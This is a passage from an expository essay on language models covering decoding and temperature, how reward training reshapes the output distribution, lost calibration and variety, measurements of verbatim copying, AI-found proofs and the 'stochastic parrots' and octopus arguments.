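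A better search would not help, because the most probable text is not typical of the model's distribution. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, explain this with a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 tosses is all heads, with a probability of about 0.08 per cent. Any particular sequence with 14 heads is about 160 times less likely, but there are 38,760 such sequences. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of more than 53 per cent, so a typical run contains far more tails than the most probable one.

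### Sampling and its adjustments

The alternative is to pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one for each token, with longer pieces for more likely tokens. By the chain rule, a program that does this at every step produces each whole text with the probability the model assigns to it. Sampling this way from the bigram model yields "the dog chased the bird" in one sentence out of sixteen, on average.

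Plain sampling from a neural network accurately reflects its distribution but often produces poor text. The network gives some probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If the implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3 per cent at each step, a figure Aboulalaâ uses as an illustration, a text of 500 tokens will contain about fifteen of them. The chance of avoiding them all is about one in four million. Each one also becomes part of the context for every later token.

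Developers therefore adjust the probabilities before sampling. One adjustment is the temperature, T, which changes each probability p(v) to

p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2. The probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 become 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625, and dividing by their total, 0.375, gives about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

| Rule | cat | dog | bird |
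|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Temperature 1 (plain sampling) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Small changes at each step compound over a long text. If ten tokens in a row had these probabilities, plain sampling would pick the most likely token all ten times in one text in 1,024. At a temperature of 0.5, this would happen in about one in 58.

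Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but still possible, while truncation removes them. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p or "nucleus" sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, and tokens whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, the program keeps the first three and rescales them to about 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. The size of the top-p group depends on the context. After "The capital of France is", one or two tokens may be enough, while the opening of a story leaves many possibilities.

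The programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to a temperature of 1, according to Aboulalaâ, but the companies do not disclose the settings of their chat products. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.95. Users now cannot change these settings on several leading models.

These adjustments usually improve the text, but they make the distribution a worse fit to the language. If people continued "the" with "cat", "dog" and "bird" half, a quarter and a quarter of the time, the unadjusted model would have an average surprise of 1.5 bits there, the lowest possible. At a temperature of 0.5, the average surprise at people's choices rises to about 1.58 bits, even though the adjusted distribution is less random, with an entropy of 1.25 bits. Under greedy decoding or truncation, the surprise is infinite when somebody uses an excluded token.

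The text people read is often not a fair sample of the model's distribution. Someone who finds a chatbot's prose monotonous may be noticing an effect of the decoding rule rather than what the model learned from its corpus.

### Comparing generated text with human text

According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that text from language models follows the law overall. However, *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that letters and spaces drawn independently at random produce a similar pattern. Obeying Zipf's law is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned anything about language.

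Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, made a more direct comparison. They trained several models on English Wikipedia, generated a million texts from each under three decoding rules, and compared these with a million human texts kept out of training. One of their measures was the largest difference, at any length, between the shares of human and generated texts shorter than that length. For the same transformer, this difference was about 3 percentage points under both plain sampling and top-p sampling but 48 points under a version of beam search, so the decoding rule alone determined how closely the generated lengths matched the human ones.

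No rule was best on every measure. Plain sampling from the transformer matched the human word-frequency curve more closely than top-p sampling did, but top-p sampling came closer to the rate at which new words appear as a human text gets longer. A trigram model under beam search produced the samples that followed Zipf's ideal curve most closely, but those samples were the worst to read.

More recent generated text is still less varied than human text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared eight million tokens of each. The human text contained 122,758 distinct words and the generated text 46,260. Distinct four-word sequences made up 89 per cent of all four-word sequences in the human text and 69 per cent in the generated text. "One of the most" occurred 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the generated text. But the generated text came from various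 models answering a limited set of prompts, so some of the repetition may come from the prompts. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of decoding from those of post-training.

### Surprise over long passages

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether a model's own text has the same average surprisal, a measure of how improbable text is under the model, as human text. The two averages would be equal for a perfect model, since its text would be statistically the same as people's. A model's text tends to be incoherent when its average surprisal is higher than that of human text, and repetitive when it is lower.

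Researchers gave models with up to 72 billion parameters the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs, and had them continue each text by plain sampling for up to 1,024 tokens. The surprise per token kept rising through the models' continuations, whereas it stayed level or fell slightly through the human originals. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had reported the same rise in GPT-2 and an older type of network.

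The drift can occur even in a model with a low cross-entropy, because cross-entropy measures the model's predictions only in contexts that people wrote. Once sampling produces an odd token, the model has to continue from a context that people rarely or never wrote, where its predictions may be much worse. Worse predictions lead to more odd tokens, and the errors accumulate.

Larger models were not much better at this in ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues suggest that the reason is the large number of rare words and ideas in language. In a simplified setting, they assume that a token derails the text if it occurred only once in training. If the frequency of the token with rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token after m training tokens is roughly proportional to

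m^(1/α − 1).

For the computer programs, α was about 1.5, so the exponent is −1/3 and a thousand times as much data would cut the chance to a tenth. For the stories, α was about 1.11 and the exponent is about −0.1, so the same improvement would take ten billion times as much data. The real models improved with size at rates fairly close to these predictions, although the comparison covers only three collections of text.

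Lowering the temperature made the models' own text more predictable to them but human text less predictable, as in the example with "cat", "dog" and "bird". Post-training had both effects, and the largest post-trained models could now predict their own text better than people's. Cao and colleagues proved that a procedure could in principle remove the mismatch without worsening the fit to human text, by accounting for how uncertain the continuation would be after each candidate token. Their procedure is impractical, but Ahmed and Singh have built a method on the same idea that needs less computation. In their tests, it produced more varied stories than top-k and top-p sampling, and another language model used as a judge preferred them.

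The rising surprise is evidence that base models model long texts imperfectly, even where they predict single tokens well. It does not suggest that they copy, because a system that could only replay its corpus would produce only human text and so would show no such rise.

### Training for reward

Decoding rules leave the model's parameters alone, but post-training changes them. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Its score for an answer y is the reward r(y). The developers then adjust the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

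average reward − β × D(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this training (in the simplest case, the base model), π is the model during training, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time with natural logarithms. β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the best strategy is to give a probability of one to the single text with the highest reward. This would be so even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best distribution is

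π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The base model gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Raters dislike the first, so its reward is 0, and like the second, so its reward is 1. With β at 0.5, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39. The products are 0.8 and about 1.48, and dividing each by their total gives new probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. The second answer is now more likely, but the first is still common because the base model strongly favoured it.

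Comparing this with the two extremes shows why it is the best compromise:

| Probability of the second answer | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 1 (always the second) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With a β of 0.1, the penalty for moving away from the base model is small, and the second answer gets a probability of 0.9998. With a β of 5, it gets only 0.23.

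The general formula takes two steps to prove. Rearranging the definition of π* gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z.

Putting this into the original quantity turns it into

β log Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the quantity is largest when π equals π*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as fitting π to the target distribution π*.

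### What the new distribution approximates

A base model is trained to match text that people write, so researchers can test its fit on new examples. The target of later training, π*, depends on the earlier model, the reward and the developers' choice of β. Nobody has written a corpus with the frequencies of π*, so researchers have no new examples to test against. According to Ruyant, assistants represent "appropriate" text, in a sense that their makers determine.

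The reward also simplifies what people like, because a reward model has to average over comparisons made by raters who want different things. Korbak and colleagues cite two influential projects in which raters agreed with one another only 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

In the earlier stage of post-training, the model trains on example answers. It is still fitting a body of text, but other models may have written much of that text, as with Alpaca. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open family of models with published training data, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The first stage for its "Think" version used about 2.3 million worked answers from two other language models, so the model was learning to approximate their output.

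The formula for π* also does not cover every system. The reward stage for Olmo 3 Think had no penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Without this penalty, the mathematical optimum is the collapsed distribution that Korbak and colleagues warn of, and how far the model moves towards it depends on how, and for how long, the developers train it.

### Lost calibration

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the tokens given a probability of 0.7 turn out to be the next token. Aboulalaâ points out that training on text pushes a base model towards calibration, because the true frequencies give the lowest possible cross-entropy. These are frequencies of what people write, so even a calibrated model can give a popular falsehood a higher probability than the truth.

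Training for reward removes the pressure to match frequencies in human text. In the example with two answers, the probability of the second answer rose from 0.2 to 0.65, although people were not writing it more often.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 22,267 factual questions to measure the effect, comparing five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. They defined a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, and compared it with how often the answers were right. Confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 1.8 percentage points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 26 points for the post-trained version.

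They also found that post-training multiplied the number of wrong answers given with at least 95 per cent confidence by between 10 and 35. The largest increase was in Qwen3-8B, from 50 to 1,768. These increases overstate the change in reliability, because post-trained models give far more answers with high confidence, both right and wrong. The share of highly confident answers that were wrong rose from 2.6 to 26 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 2.6 to 11 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

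Some of the increase came from the chat format used to question the post-trained models. But when Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models and their base versions the same bare prompts, the post-trained models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors. Larger, newer assistants may do better, but Cao and colleagues' results on models of up to 72 billion parameters point in the same direction.

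### Lost variety

Post-trained models also give more uniform answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) put 200 questions to the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, ten times each, and grouped answers with similar wording. The ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average for the base model and 3.58 for the post-trained model. All ten answers were alike for 1 per cent of questions before post-training and 28.5 per cent after.

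Karouzos and colleagues traced where Olmo 3's answers lost their variety. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from arithmetic to fiction, and used a separate program to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The final Think model kept 38 per cent of the base model's variety, and the Instruct model, which answers without writing out its reasoning, kept 34 per cent. Sixteen answers from the base model had as much variety as about 3.4 completely different answers, compared with about 1.8 after post-training.

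Most of the variety was lost in training on examples, not in training on rewards. Olmo 3 Think lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety in the first stage, when it learned from the two other models' answers, and the reward stage then restored about 4 per cent. Versions trained on rewards straight from the base model kept 93 per cent on average. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the aim of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. That is right about the optimum, but the Olmo 3 results show that a real model can stop well short of it, and that a narrow set of examples can reduce variety more.

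The loss is easy to miss because the wording may become more varied at the same time. On the fiction prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it was writing much the same story in different words. When another language model compared the stories in pairs, it still rated Think's above the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

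Variety can also fall because a model makes fewer mistakes. A base model that gives five different answers to a sum has more variety than one that always gives the right answer. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the loss of variety again, counting only correct answers. In a test of following instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained, so most of it was a real loss of variety among correct answers. In a set of programming problems, only 38 per cent remained.

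The narrowing was in the parameters. Both versions of Olmo 3 used a temperature of 0.6 in these tests, so the decoding rule cannot explain the difference between them. Variety also did not return when the researchers stopped Think from writing out its reasoning before it answered.

### Whether an assistant is still a language model

In one strict sense, an assistant is no longer a language model. Resnik's definition requires a distribution created to approximate the language, and post-training makes that approximation less accurate in order to produce better answers. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish a generative model, which should capture a whole range of samples, from a policy, which should choose the best action, and training for reward alone treats the system as a policy.

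The formula for π* multiplies a base probability by another factor, exp(r/β), just as IBM's speech recogniser multiplied P(W) by P(A | W). Jelinek's group called only P(W) the "language model", not the product. By that usage, an assistant is not a language model, although a language model influences its output.

On the other reading, an assistant is a language model with a different target. It still gives every string a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Aboulalaâ calls the result of post-training "a deformation of a probability law" and considers it still within the probabilistic framework. Korbak and colleagues' own proposal also supports this reading. They treat the base model as a prior belief about text and the reward as evidence. π* is then the updated belief, which post-training approximates.

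The second reading is mathematically sound wherever the formula applies, but it weakens the word "model". Suppose a tourist board asks the meteorologist to adjust the program that invents a year of weather so that it produces more dry weekends while staying fairly close to the town's records. The new program is still a probability distribution over sequences of wet and dry days. But calling it a model of the town's weather would be misleading, and an engineer planning a reservoir should use the old one.

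Linguists can use a system's probabilities to estimate how people write. A base model's probabilities are imperfect estimates of this. An assistant's probabilities also reflect what raters preferred and which example answers the developers chose, and someone who has only the assistant cannot separate these influences from the patterns of the language.

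## How much of the text a model writes is copied

The extraction tests on *Harry Potter* do not show how much of a model's everyday output is copied word for word from its training text. A model that can reproduce a whole novel may rarely copy from it when asked for a letter or a recipe.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* measured both in the same three base models. The researchers gave the models several kinds of prompt, had them write up to 256 tokens each time, and searched the complete training corpora for runs of at least 50 tokens that matched. The ranges cover the different models and corpora:

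| Prompt | Outputs containing a 50-token match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from an unseen text similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4 per cent figure is for Olmo 3 32B, which mostly reproduced coding exercises and code when it had no prompt. Other long matches were software licences and standard web pages. Frequent repetition in the corpus does not explain all of the copying, since 6.6 per cent of another model's unprompted outputs contained a 50-token passage that appears only once in the corpus. How much a model copies depends heavily on the text it is given to continue, so a single percentage cannot describe its copying in general.

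### Searching for word sequences

To measure copying, researchers usually take every sequence of n consecutive words in a text and check whether it occurs in the training corpus. The share that does not occur is the text's n-gram novelty. Suppose the corpus is again "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat saw the bird", and the model writes "the dog chased the bird":

| n | Sequences in the sentence | Missing from the corpus |
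|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | none |
| 2 | 4 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 1 ("chased the bird") |
| 4 | 2 | 1 ("dog chased the bird") |
| 5 | 1 | 1 (the whole sentence) |

Every pair of words matches, although the sentence is new. Matches run longer in a real corpus, but they still become rare as length increases. If a writer has four equally plausible choices for each next word, a text can continue in about a million ways over ten words (4¹⁰) and about 10¹⁸ ways over 30 (4³⁰). A corpus of a trillion words has room for all the ten-word continuations but for at most about one in a million of the 30-word ones. A three-word match is therefore almost no evidence of copying, while a 50-word match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

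People also repeat titles, idioms and stock phrases, so a model's copying rate means little without the rate for human writing. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) made the first detailed comparison in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, using a set of tests called RAVEN. They gave four models the openings of 1,000 texts kept out of training, had each model continue each opening for about 1,000 words, and compared the continuations with what the human authors had written next. Three of the models were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth was GPT-2.

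In the Wikipedia models' output, 2 to 3 per cent of word pairs were new, against 6 per cent in the human text. Of three-word sequences, 17 to 22 per cent were new in the models' output and 31 per cent in the human text. For sequences longer than six words, however, the models' text was more novel than the human text, because the models joined familiar short phrases in unfamiliar ways.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the models were putting new words into old sentence patterns. They used a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to reduce each sentence to its structure, then looked for the same structure in the training text. About three quarters of the Wikipedia models' sentences had a structure that no training sentence had, much the same as for the human text. Links between individual words, such as a particular noun serving as the subject of a particular verb,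 were new less often in the models' text (7 or 8 per cent) than in the human text (13 per cent).

GPT-2 made up words, including "IKEA-ness" and "Swissified". It formed 96 per cent of its new words correctly, though it also wrote "752th". McCoy and colleagues had to check these words against the training text, because people can't reliably guess which words a large corpus lacks. When they looked up 92 basic irregular English verbs, they found the mistaken regular form of every one, such as "becomed" or "teached", in that text.

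A few of GPT-2's outputs matched its training text for more than 1,000 words. The long passages that models copied tended to recur in the training text. All three models trained on Wikipedia produced the same hundred-word passage, which occurs 56 times in their training text.

### A larger corpus and a better comparison

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, ran a similar test on the Pythia models, whose corpus, the Pile, has 334 billion tokens. Their largest model, with 12 billion parameters, gave almost the opposite pattern:

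| Length of sequence | New in the model's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model repeated 7 per cent of its ten-token sequences from the corpus, compared with 2 per cent for people. Many of the longer matches were pieces of licences and standard code. One 64-token match came from a software licence that appears about 45,000 times in the Pile.

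Merrill and colleagues suggest that larger models and corpora may explain the difference from the earlier results. The choice of human text may also matter. They first compared the model's text with documents that the Pile's makers had kept out of training, and the model looked more original at every sequence length. But a quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text, apparently because the Pile contains duplicates. They then used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete, which are the source of the human figures in the table. McCoy and colleagues took their human texts from the same collections as the training texts, so duplicates may also have made their models look more original by comparison on long sequences.

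Larger Pythia models copied somewhat more than smaller ones, but the decoding rule had a stronger effect. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the share of ten-token sequences that were novel from 93 to 71 per cent. With a beam search that kept eight partial texts, novelty stayed near zero even for sequences of 100 tokens, and the model wrote one document containing 408 consecutive tokens from the corpus. The amount of copying measured in the same model could therefore vary widely with the decoding rule.

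### Ordinary requests to chatbots

The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their training data, so Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) searched ten terabytes of web text for *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google ordinary tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a travel post, and counted how much of each answer lay in strings of at least 50 characters (about eight words) that appeared online.

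The averages for the different chatbots ranged from about 7 to 15 per cent. The rate was highest for encyclopaedia articles, at over 27 per cent, and much lower for creative writing. For human writing on comparable tasks, the median was zero. The human average for film reviews was over 7 per cent, but only because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped almost entirely with existing text, 101 contained copies of older reviews from the same site.

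Eight words is a low threshold for copying, because while some of the matching strings were distinctive, others were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". To separate memorised text from common phrasing, Aerni and colleagues asked the models for news articles about events before and after their training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so stock phrases cannot account for all of it. Long matches were rare, with about 2.5 per cent of answers containing a match of 100 characters and about one in 10,000 containing a match of 1,000.

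Researchers have since made smaller checks on newer chatbots. *StoryScope* (2026) compared AI-written stories with matching human stories and flagged 0.70 per cent of 50,672 comparisons as having a high risk of memorisation. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examined papers that GPT models, including a version of GPT-6, wrote from the titles and abstracts of real papers. Apart from wording in the abstracts, the new papers shared almost no 13-word sequences with the originals. Both checks compared each text with only one likely source, so they would miss anything a model had copied from elsewhere.

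### Tracing an answer to documents

When a model's training text is public, anyone can now look for the documents behind an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training text, including its post-training examples, in about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

The tool is fast because a program has sorted every position in the corpus in advance, alphabetically by the text that begins there. Looking up a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the word, and repeating. About 42 halvings reduce 4.6 trillion entries to one. The tool finds the longest match starting at each point in the answer, keeps the matches made up of the rarest combinations of words, and displays up to ten documents for each.

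In one example, an OLMo model solved a problem from an American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of the calculation word for word in the post-training examples. The line works out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. Many correct solutions to such problems would contain the same line, so the match does not mean that the model copied the solution. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an output. If a phrase occurs in a thousand documents, removing any one of them from training would probably make no difference.

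### What matching misses

A search for exact matches misses close paraphrases. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, built a measure that can include them. For each minimum match length, they calculated the share of a text's words that lay outside every match of at least that length, then added up the shares. A text that someone could piece together from long fragments of web pages gets a low score. Human novelists scored 52 per cent higher than the models when only exact matches were counted, and 102 per cent higher when close paraphrases were included. The exact searches had therefore made the models look more original than they were, at least relative to the novelists.

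Copied structure is harder still to find. If a model changes "total = price + tax" to "sum = cost + duty", the line does the same calculation but shares no names with the original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that, on code with renamed parts, OLMoTrace worked well for pieces of seven tokens but badly for pieces longer than 15, because each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many other programs also contained. In prose, none of the word-sequence tests would detect a story that retold another story's plot in new words.

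Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of most commercial models, even for exact matches. Aerni and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound because the companies may have trained on private or more recent text that was missing from the web collection.

High novelty does not show originality either, since a string of random words would also be highly novel. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions from human and AI-written fiction. An expression counted as creative if it was original and made sense both by itself and in its context. For the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91 per cent of the judgements were "not creative". GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was very novel but did not work in its context. A writer judged "Even when you're here, you're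 not here" creative, although nearly all of its short word sequences are common. N-gram novelty can rule out word-for-word copying, but it is a poor measure of anything more.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation only by looking up replies. Programmers have already written a sensible response to everything a person might type. The machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, but most philosophers agree with Block that it would not be intelligent. They conclude that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it.

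A language model cannot be a complete table of this kind. If there were ten plausible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and far more than a model could store. A more realistic worry is that a model stores many answers and retrieves the one closest to the question.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I*, Millière and Buckner treat copying as the default hypothesis, which evidence must rule out. One reason to take it seriously is that neural networks can learn the labels of millions of examples that researchers have labelled at random, which is possible only by memorising them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024) cites evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems that were missing from its training text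 than on those it may have seen.

Their answer is still mostly no. They accept that models can repeat large parts of their training text, but argue that models also blend patterns from it flexibly enough to produce new output, and that memorisation cannot explain everything the models do. They acknowledge that this does not show what the models are doing instead, and to find out they recommend intervention experiments like those researchers have used to look for grammar inside networks.

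A language model could only look up finished answers that appear in its training text, because nobody writes other replies for it in advance. A correct answer that is missing from that text is therefore evidence against lookup, and the evidence is stronger when the answer is long and hard to find by chance. The same test would not work on Block's machine, because his programmers could have written replies that nobody had used before.

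### Solutions to open problems

There are now examples of such answers in mathematics. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination computer scientists had wanted for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three credited the main ideas to an AI model and described their own work as checking, simplifying and clarifying them.

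The same week, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of an n-by-n table needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that this is not true of the permanent. In Anthropic's proof, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

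exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)),

where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since n^k equals exp(k log n), both expressions eventually overtake every fixed power of n. The different exponents suggest that the two systems did not both find the same finished proof in their training text.

A model's training text can contain the statement of an open problem and failed attempts to solve it. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about quantum computing in 2009, and a decade later Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. A system that could only repeat text might have reproduced that attempt. Aaronson announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that an AI had found a proof.

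These results show that the finished proofs were not copied verbatim. A minor problem might have an unnoticed solution in an obscure paper, but that is very unlikely for several problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Parts of a proof may still be copied, since proofs normally contain standard definitions and known arguments.

They do not rule out recombination either. A talk abstract posted in Aaronson's *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category* (2026) describes the main innovation in another recent proof as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". Hadamard codes, which add a lot of redundancy to a message, and tests that use random noise are familiar tools in the field. One could call the construction a recombination of the two, though much published mathematics also combines known tools in new ways. Millière and Buckner point out that many empiricist philosophers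 have thought creativity could be based on flexibly copying abstract patterns from experience.

Calling a proof a recombination also doesn't explain how the system chose the pieces. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, with two plausible choices at each. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences of steps, so even if a trillion trillion of them led to a proof, choosing at random would practically never find one, and something has to guide the choice. A critic can still argue that understanding guides a mathematician but not a model. That is an accusation of mimicry, and searching a corpus can't test it.

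It is also unclear how much of the guidance comes from learning to predict text. Post-training can reward a model for correct answers, and software can reject its mistakes. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A checker cannot produce a proof by itself, but it lets a system make many wrong attempts and keep the parts that work. To find out how much the base model contributes, researchers would have to give it the same problems and tools without post-training.

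## The claim that models are "stochastic parrots"

The best-known accusation of mimicry is that language models are "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Bender, Gebru and colleagues used the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a conference paper about the risks of building ever larger models. Most of the paper is about other risks, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in text from the Internet. The parrot comparison appears in one short passage, which makes several claims.

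### What the passage asserts

The passage starts with how people understand one another. A speaker chooses words with the listener's knowledge in mind, and the listener works out what the speaker was trying to convey. Readers do the same with an author they have never met, by forming a rough picture of the author and what they took for granted.

Bender and colleagues argue that text from a language model is not grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. They say it could not be, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine is unable to do so. In their view, any sense that readers find in the text is therefore an illusion produced by their own command of the language. They describe the model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed",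 guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning.

A linguistic form is the part of language that people can see or hear, such as letters or sounds. The passage sets no minimum length for the sequences, so its description fits a new sentence as well as a copied one. The paper treats copying as a separate danger. It warns that people can get large models to reveal specific information from their training data, such as personal details, and says this risk is different because it does not depend on the text seeming coherent.

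"Haphazardly" is the weakest word in the passage. If it means that models combine words without regard to structure, the experiments on verb agreement and question formation are strong evidence against it. If it means without regard to meaning, it repeats what the rest of the sentence already says.

The remark about training data also faces an obvious objection, raised by Salvaggio (2026) in *🎯🦜*, that much of the Internet consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. Salvaggio answers that the data preserve the form of these exchanges but not the intent behind them, which seems a fair account of what Bender and colleagues meant. But a letter is still evidence of what its writer wanted, and their passage does not explain why a system could not learn from such evidence.

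### The argument from form to meaning

The explanation comes from an earlier paper. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding), argued roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, namely what people use those forms to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
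3. Forms alone do not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.
4. Therefore a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

They write the meaning relation as

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. M is a collection of pairs (e, i), each joining an expression to an intent that it can evoke. "It's cold in here" might be paired with the intent to report the temperature and also with the intent to get someone to close a window. To understand an expression is to get from e to the right i.

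A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same in every context. A speaker chooses an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The listener recovers that meaning and then uses knowledge of the situation to infer the intent. On this view, a training corpus contains only expressions, without the meanings or intents paired with them.

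Most of the dispute is about the third step. To support it, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but without any record of what the programs do when they run. They ask this model to run one. They also imagine a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and ask it to count the jumping dogs in a picture. They admit that both tests are "ridiculous" and patently unfair, but argue that the unfairness reveals what the training data lack.

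They also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from playing with a Mandarin speaker but not from recordings. This is good evidence that children need interaction to learn a language, but weaker evidence about language models, which learn very differently.

### The octopus

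In the paper's best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

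The octopus handles small talk easily. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus cannot tell what "rope" or "coconut" stands for, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, so it sends that. A is satisfied because A supplies all the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would fail here, because the answer requires connecting words to things. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear problem.

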